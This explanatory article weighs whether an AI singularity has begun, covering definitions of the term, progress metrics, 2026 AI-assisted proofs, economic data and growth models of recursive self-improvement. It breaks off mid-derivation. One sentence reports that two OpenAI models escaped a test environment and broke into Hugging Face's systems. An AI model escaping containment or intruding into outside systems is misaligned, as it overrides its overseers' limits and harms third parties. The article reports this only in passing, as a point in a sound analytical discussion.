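# Has an AI singularity begun, will self-improving AI bring one, or do physical limits prevent it?

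## What "singularity" means and how AI progress is measured

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when artificial intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or follow. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea for decades before any machine could hold a conversation. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them, and people who follow the field closely fall into three camps. One thinks the singularity has already begun. Another thinks it will come once AI does most of the research that produces better AI. The third thinks limits on computing power, energy, data and physical work will hold progress back.

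Much of the disagreement about an AI singularity is over what the word means. If one person uses "singularity" to mean a long acceleration and another uses it to mean a machine smarter than everyone, they can look at the same evidence, give opposite answers, and both be right. To judge a claim about the singularity, readers need to know which meaning the speaker intends and what evidence would show the claim is wrong.

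### Four senses of the word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary human progress in mind. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, brought machines into the discussion. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that such a machine would design still better ones and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

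Under Good's demanding definition, a machine is not ultraintelligent if the best person can still match it at even one intellectual activity. The modern term, superintelligence, is slightly looser and means AI that outperforms the best humans at *virtually* all intellectual tasks. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but doesn't affect his definition.

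Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, emphasized that people could not foresee what would follow the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer, a network, people closely joined to machines or biologically improved brains. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and four years of that range remain. The essay also describes a failure scenario in which hardware progress levels off because engineers cannot automate the design work, and the world ends up with very powerful machines that never "wake up".

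Loss of foresight is harder to test than superhuman ability. People misjudged technology long before AI, so a few failed expert predictions would not be enough to show it. One workable test would be to record forecasters' dated predictions and check how far ahead they still beat a crude guess. Near a singularity in Vinge's sense, that span should shrink towards zero.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a researcher at Google, predicts a singularity around 2045. It describes the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps the date but describes the event more narrowly as a merger with AI, in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. Both books use the word "singularity" as a metaphor, since the growth they describe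 is extreme but its rate stays finite.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. He projects that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world will then be spending a billion times that sum, about $10¹², on computing each year. That will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, so a year's spending will buy a billion times the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil places the singularity at that point. AI Impacts could not see why he chose a billion times rather than one or a thousand, and the choice does look arbitrary.

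The hardware forecast requires going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about fifteen years, which is thirty doublings, or one every six months. Kurzweil's own figure for the years between the two books is an 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar, or one doubling about every seventeen months, so progress would have to speed up a great deal. The merger will have happened only when people do much of their thinking on hardware outside their skulls. But Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", so anyone who counts this transition as part of the singularity can say that it had begun by then.

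In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people muddled the different senses of "singularity". Taken strictly, the senses exclude one another. Extending a smooth curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is the kind of prediction that Vinge's strict claim rules out. A smooth curve also conflicts with the sense that Yudkowsky shared with Good, in which progress leaves the old curve as soon as machines take over the research. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

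In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how many further improvements of similar size one AI improvement sets off. He illustrates the arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but does not offer it as evidence about AI. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. The Chicago reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, *k* is about 2.3. Similarly, AI self-improvement dies out if each improvement sets off fewer than one more. If the number is slightly above one, self-improvement resembles economic growth, and people have some time to react. If it is far above one, the result is an intelligence explosion.

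This sense has the clearest test of the four. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, when a process that is good at improving other processes is turned on itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", where "FOOM" means a sudden runaway. On this view, progress at anything like a human pace is extremely unlikely. So if AI systems did nearly all AI research for several years and progress carried on much as before, the claim would be false. People also disagree about how long takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, would last. A "fast" takeoff lasts months or less, and a "slow" one lasts years.

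### Five notions that often run together

Working researchers do not keep these meanings apart either. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, though one company scientist said "I view it as an event horizon", which is close to Vinge's sense. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as though it followed naturally from automating AI research. It may, but there are many steps between a useful coding tool and a transformed economy, and the process can stop at any of them.

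Uplift is the factor by which AI raises an AI researcher's output. One interviewee expected tools that multiply coding speed by five. With such tools, if coding fills half of the working week and the other half takes as long as before, the same work would take 60% of the time, an uplift of about 1.7. This would not be full automation, because people would still choose every experiment.

Full automation means that AI does the whole job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a slightly different concept, automatability, as AI's ability to make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or because they adopt new tools slowly.

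Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human researchers and computing power stop growing. Good's argument passes straight from automation to the explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues object that the step can fail. A little algebra shows how. Let *A* stand for the quality of the methods for training AI, and hold staff and computing power fixed. Suppose that methods improve at the rate

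d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ

so that the growth rate, which is this divided by *A*, equals *A*^(φ−1). The exponent φ is an elasticity: the percentage by which research speeds up when methods get 1% better. If φ is 0.5, then by the time methods are a hundred times better, their growth rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was. AI could be doing every bit of the research and progress would still slow down, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If φ is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential. Only above 1 does the growth rate itself rise, and that is self-sustaining acceleration. The definition does not require the human researchers to leave. It only requires that their number need not grow.

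Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense of growth without bound in finite time. If φ is fixed at 2 and *A* starts at 1, then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Nothing real becomes infinite, and the elasticity need not stay fixed. If methods improve at the rate *A* log *A*, the elasticity is always a little above 1 and growth speeds up forever, but *A* is finite on every date. Kurzweil calls this curve "double" exponential. The acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose AI is mainly good at tuning the low-level code that runs on chips, and this code already gets half of the possible performance out of them. Tuning can then give only one more doubling, however capable the AI is.

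Looser definitions of "intelligence explosion" are common, and they change the answer. Field and colleagues told interviewees that it meant AI developing better AI, with capabilities growing exponentially and people eventually not needed. Steady exponential growth would fit that description, but Cunningham and colleagues would not count it even as self-sustaining acceleration, let alone as an explosion. Writers also disagree about how much besides software must improve. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. The software-only kind could move fastest, because new factories take much longer than new training runs.

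Economic transformation is a separate matter. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capabilities into "narrow" ones that help improve algorithms and "broad" ones that raise economic output. A computer can score a faster training algorithm in seconds, but it can't score the running of a hospital ward that way. AI could therefore improve very quickly at designing AI while hospitals and building sites worked much as they do now. The reverse is also possible. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do skilled work, and concluded that it would double in size within months. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's model includes no mind smarter than an existing human.

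### How developers make a model, and what compute does

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He holds that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

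This training produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. The next stage is post-training, which relies above all on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts its internal numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Often a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program the model has written. Recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

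All of this requires computing work, or compute. Training compute builds the final model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that are doing research. Experiments take a large share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. The distinction matters for the third camp's case because a company may have plenty of compute for answering customers' questions but too little for testing new ideas.

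Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it is the precise version of the *A* in the algebra above. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency figures depend heavily on what they cover. The same paper lists estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with four times the compute and three times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute.

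### Three yardsticks

Most evidence about the speed of AI progress uses one of three measures. Each can improve faster because a developer bought more chips or hired more people. Faster improvement on any of them is therefore not enough to establish self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition occurs with those inputs held fixed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one number. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, so older and newer models are often tested on different ones. To make their results comparable, the index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. In Epoch AI's table of scores, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) has 147, GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150, and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) has about 159.

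Nobody knows how much ability a point on this scale represents. As with IQ, the step from 140 to 150 may not be the same gain in ability as the step from 150 to 160, so a bend in the line may partly reflect how the scale works. The margins of error are also wide compared with the gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro came out within a month of each other and scored two points apart, with overlapping ranges. Benchmarks also cover only what their makers can mark. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and did not find it on one, which was built from a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives models just five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such conditions.

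A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and gives the same tasks to the model, which usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may finish a task of that length much sooner than a person would. The figure does not mean that it can replace an employee for an afternoon, because it would fail about half of such tasks, and at a stricter success rate the horizon is shorter. METR's tasks are also mostly software engineering, where goals are clear and results are easy to check, so a long horizon on them is weak evidence about work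 in which someone first has to find out what the problem is.

Pretraining loss is how badly a base model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to what really came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token)

Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki's post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose only from 37% to 40%. Users noticed a far bigger difference, so the loss is not a direct measure of usefulness.

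Loss has the advantage of needing no exam questions, so it cannot run out of hard ones, but it depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's loss figures have fallen faster since early 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), they cover 13 models on one fixed set of data from the company's own codebase. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, and a model could improve at OpenAI's code faster than at everything else.

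Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. For example, writing out its reasoning makes a model much better at mathematics without changing its perplexity. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates the size of this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, ECI scores rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, AI would still advance at about half its usual speed even with no further improvement in pretraining.

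## The claim that the singularity has already begun

The most prominent people who say that the singularity has begun run AI companies, and they rarely say which sense of the word they mean. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closest to a definition in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). *Past the event horizon?* explained that Altman meant researchers were using AI to help them build better AI (Kahn, 2025), which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He did not mean that a machine was rewriting itself. On 25 July 2026 he went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

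Altman expects a gradual transition in which people stay in control and daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that, on this view, every new AI capability could count as a sign that the transition has arrived. It is hard to think of anything in an ordinary year that would count against this view.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, has used the word more freely. In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, according to LaPresse (2026). The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Davos the same month that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year, and would arrive by 2027 at the latest. He can't have meant the word in Good's sense, because he thought the superhuman machine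 was still to come. In February, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reported that Musk saw the singularity beginning in a website where AI agents post messages to each other.

By 22 November Musk was writing that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news report that a forum user reposted (srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*). The same day, he wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports that his own test for superintelligence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because that would show AI doing something beyond current human ability. Doing something beyond human ability is a much lower standard than Good's, and chess programs met it two decades ago.

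Both men profit if people believe them. Musk made his January claim as his AI company, xAI, closed a $20 billion funding round, and in February SpaceX bought xAI in a $1.25 trillion deal ahead of a stock-market listing, Fortune reported. His record of predicting AI progress is also poor. He predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it failed to appear (Electrek, 2026).

Some of the critics have interests too. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney direct an executive-education programme. Their article *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) appears on the programme's website above an offer of custom courses. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has a public bet on what AI will be able to do.

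Other industry leaders speak more cautiously. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describes "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence is arriving soon and treated unconstrained self-improvement as a future danger, Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

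### The argument in three premises

Neither Altman nor Musk has set out an argument step by step, but their remarks suggest this one:

1. AI now makes discoveries at or beyond the level of leading human experts.
2. It makes them at a rising rate.
3. The process feeds itself, because AI helps to build the better AI that makes the next discoveries.

If all three premises are true, change should soon become too fast to follow, and it would be fair to say the singularity has started. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, since discoveries could also become more frequent just because companies buy more chips.

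In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) bases the case on six days in November. During those days, a mathematician working with AI released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. A historian also used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes. The week was remarkable, but its results can support only the first premise, because establishing a rate requires a longer record.

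### What AI proved in the autumn of 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. He had tied the prime numbers to a function, now called the zeta function, and conjectured that all the points where it equals zero lie on one straight line, apart from a set that is easy to describe. If he was right, the primes thin out about as regularly as they could.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Alpöge pointed out the direction and Claude proposed the decisive chain of steps, which uses theta lifting. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work before it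 found those steps.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of code, and there is no paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a version in ordinary language, but that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He is still working to understand the mathematics himself.

The code is in Lean, a language in which people write out every definition and every step of a proof so that a program can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how:

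- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, went through the file and accepted it.

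Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false result. Huxiu notes that Claude wrote one of them. Lean's own checker and the ones from outside contributors do not depend on Claude's, so the checking is not circular.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected at once. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that AI companies use such milestones as publicity. The timing invites suspicion, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. Alpöge admitted that the timing was bad but denied a commercial motive. None of this affects whether the proof is correct. But a correct proof that its own author cannot yet fully explain is a small example of change that people cannot follow, which is close to what Vinge had in mind. Mathematicians are now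 trying to understand the proof, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI's models have needed less guidance. On 6 October the company released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to the Quanta report that Torres cites. It also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more if P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe.

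The proof has a Lean version, so a computer could check this one too. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post from October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in the proof is completely new. That counts against the old suspicion that language models only recombine what they have read.

Human experts were sometimes close behind. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress, made with Alpöge on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. So the first premise is true of mathematics, and on some problems AI has gone beyond what the best people had managed. This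 does not show that AI can do the same in subjects where no computer can check the answer.

### Whether discovery has sped up

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tested the second premise in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* They collected all the public records of discoveries they could find in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the trend in each field changed around January 2026. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, because people don't always mention AI's help. They used AI agents to gather and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain.

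| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of Stockfish, a chess program, on fixed hardware | about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | no sign of acceleration |
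| Best proved limit on the steps needed to multiply large matrices | tiny gains since 2010 | no sign of acceleration |

Reports of security flaws rose the most. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. AI's role is less clear at Microsoft, where flaws are appearing at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate but only 1.3% show any sign of AI involvement. Some of the rise may come from people spending more money to look for flaws. The extra flaws seem to matter less than the older ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws grew by 45%, while the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by 10%.

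METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but this was hard to measure because the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries and the best-known lists of open problems are short. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from such lists. Solutions to the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős had also become more frequent, but their dates are unreliable. Part of that increase came in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain.

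The autumn's results have made this part of the study out of date. When METR published it, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, and METR judged the list too sparse to show a trend. AI then helped to solve two more within eleven weeks. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* still reported that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Claude had just tried and failed to prove it, though it found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt.

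Most research seems to have continued at its usual speed, at least until the summer, even as a few famous proofs appeared. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined a large set of arXiv papers in June. He found that papers did not contain more results than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022.

METR's findings on algorithms bear on the third premise, because AI would have to find better algorithms to speed up its own development. METR followed seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The most relevant record comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI made five of the recorded contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. METR calls the overall result "somewhat of a puzzle", because a research team reported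 in January that AI had beaten the best known answer on all five optimization problems it tried.

This is a weak test, however. One of the seven records ends with a software release from 2025 and another has not changed since 2023, so neither could have shown a bend in 2026. AI companies may also be keeping their best methods secret. The gains they have announced are modest. In 2025 a Google DeepMind system made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main model, by 1%. AI does feed back into its own development, but these records do not show the feedback getting stronger.

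### The objections after the autumn's results

Riemer and Peter argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's internal numbers are fixed after training, and using the model does not change them. A smarter model requires another training run, with data that people have selected, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. All this was still true in December, but it weakens the claim less than they suppose. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, even though its internal numbers were fixed. Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better successor, even if it cannot alter itself while it runs. The successor could then be trained in the usual way.

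Riemer and Peter add that people start every round of improvement, and this part of the objection still holds. Axios reported in August that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computers. As long as AI development needs this work, the process is not running on its own. Finding out how much of the work AI has taken over requires evidence about research inside the companies, which mathematical proofs do not provide.

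In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group told Fortune afterwards that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Riemer and Peter agree that AI systems have no goals of their own. In the autumn, people still chose the famous problems, but AI increasingly chooses how to work on a problem. The Anthropic employee who set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer was not a mathematician, and he left the mathematical choices to the model. None of the usual senses of "singularity" requires AI to have goals of its own, however. A system that pursued only the goals people gave it could still advance beyond their ability to predict it.

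Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that AI could "surpass" human intelligence, because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI is far better than people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good reason to distrust a single score for intelligence, but Good's definition doesn't need one, since it compares machines and people one activity at a time. AI still falls short by that definition. For example, part of a mathematician's job is to explain proofs so that other people can understand them, and Claude's attempt to explain the Riemann proof was the 250,000 pages of "slop".

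In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus considers several definitions of the singularity and finds that none has been met. People have not merged with computers, and they can still switch AI off. He listed ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and judged that current systems could do at most two. He wrote before the autumn's results, so the count may be out of date, but his points about merging and switching off still hold.

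His claim that people can still see ahead looks weaker now. After OpenAI's October release, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot, but the proof came within weeks.

### The economy

Musk says that the singularity will bring extraordinary abundance. If it had begun to do so, output, productivity or employment should look unusual by now. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (economist Jason Furman, November 2026) estimated that building data centres had so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the stock-market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, but the stock-market effect could easily reverse. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026)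 reported that the Nasdaq share index lost its entire gain for 2026 in the week of Wang's warning.

Furman's figures mostly reflect what people spend on AI and what they expect from it. AI's benefits to workers should show up in productivity, but he calls the evidence of gains there "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, with growth at the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double, whereas output doubles within months in Hanson's model of an economy that runs on copied minds.

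The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it did not detect a fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little connection to AI. AI may well be making it harder for some young people to start a career. That would be a serious problem, but an economy in the middle of a singularity should show much larger effects.

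A defender can reply that economic change takes time. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to GDP, and companies need years to reorganize their work around a new tool. This is a fair defense of the narrower claim that a singularity has begun in research, but not of the claim that the economy has already changed.

### Which senses of the claim hold

The claim is true in the loosest sense, in which the singularity is a long acceleration that has reached an early stage. AI helps to build better AI, as Altman said in 2025, and it is making mathematical discoveries faster than people can digest them. But this hardly distinguishes 2026 from earlier years, since Kurzweil already saw early stages in 2005.

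If "singularity" means superintelligence, the claim is false, whatever Musk's test implies. AI can beat every mathematician at some problems and still fail at tasks that ordinary professionals do well. The claim is also false if "singularity" means Kurzweil's merger of people with machines, or an economy that AI has transformed.

It is undecided whether the singularity has begun in Vinge's sense, the loss of foresight. Mathematicians badly misjudged how soon the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved, but one surprise in one subject does not show that people in general can predict less far ahead than they used to.

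It is also unknown whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun. AI companies kept adding chips throughout 2026, so no one can tell from the year's discoveries what would have happened without the added chips. Both this question and the claim that an intelligence explosion is underway depend on how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of it.

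## The argument from automated AI research to an intelligence explosion

The idea that AI research could feed on itself goes back to I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", and he thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Step by step, his argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
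2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can.
4. The better machine could design one that is better still, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence would explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good never stated step 4, though Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it is implicit in the passage. But even with step 4, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later machine takes twice as long as the one before. Every machine is better than the last, but after a thousand years there have been only about ten generations.

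The argument therefore needs another premise, that each improvement makes the next one come faster even though improvements get harder to find. They will probably get harder to find because a research field can make each discovery only once. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicate text from their training data and corrected a poor balance between model size and the amount of data, so they can't get those gains again. Whether better AI researchers can overcome this growing difficulty depends on quantities that Good's argument doesn't include.

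### Three kinds of growth

The growth equation from earlier makes this premise exact. In it, the quality of AI methods, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*

*A* starts at 1, where the rate is 1 a year for any value of *p*. The exponent *p* is the elasticity called φ earlier.

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
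| 1.5 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The pattern comes from how long each doubling takes. With *p* at 0.5, the first doubling takes 10 months, the second takes 14 and the third takes 20. With *p* at 1, every doubling takes a little over 8 months. With *p* at 1.5, the doublings take 7 months, then 5, then 3.5, and infinitely many of them fit into two years.

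The curves look similar at first. After a year they are at 2.25, 2.72 and 4, and someone using a rough measure of progress could easily miss the difference. By the time the difference is obvious, the steepest curve is only a few months from its end.

Ord gives another reason, apart from physical limits, why a real quantity would not become infinite. In the equation, every tiny gain feeds back immediately, whereas real research goes in rounds. A company builds a model, uses it for research, and builds the results into the next model. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If *p* is 1.5 but gains feed back only once every three months, *A* is about 18 at year two, when the smooth curve becomes infinite, and about 1,700 a year later.

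Ord proves that growth of this kind can never reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AI researchers run on chips, and they work out how to double the chips' speed, which also doubles their own. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In reality, the time needed to make chips and train models cannot shrink to zero, so an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense is very unlikely. But going from 18 to 1,700 in a year would still be explosive in practice, and the rest of the argument concerns growth of that sort.

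### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Whether *p* is above 1 depends on several things that researchers might measure separately. Cunningham and colleagues find them by following a gain in algorithmic efficiency around the loop:

- A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the next model *c* percent more capable.
- Each 1% of extra capability adds *b* percent to research effort, which counts human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute together.
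- Each 1% of extra research effort speeds up the discovery of improvements by *a* percent.

Through one pass of the loop, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by *a* × *b* × *c* percent. Past discoveries also make later ones easier or harder to find without any help from AI, and this direct effect is *d* percent. The total effect, *d* + *abc*, is the exponent *p*.

The growth rate of efficiency rises only if discovery speeds up by more than 1% for each 1% gain. So the condition is *d* + *abc* > 1. Subtracting *d* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

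[*a* / (1 − *d*)] × *b* × *c* > 1

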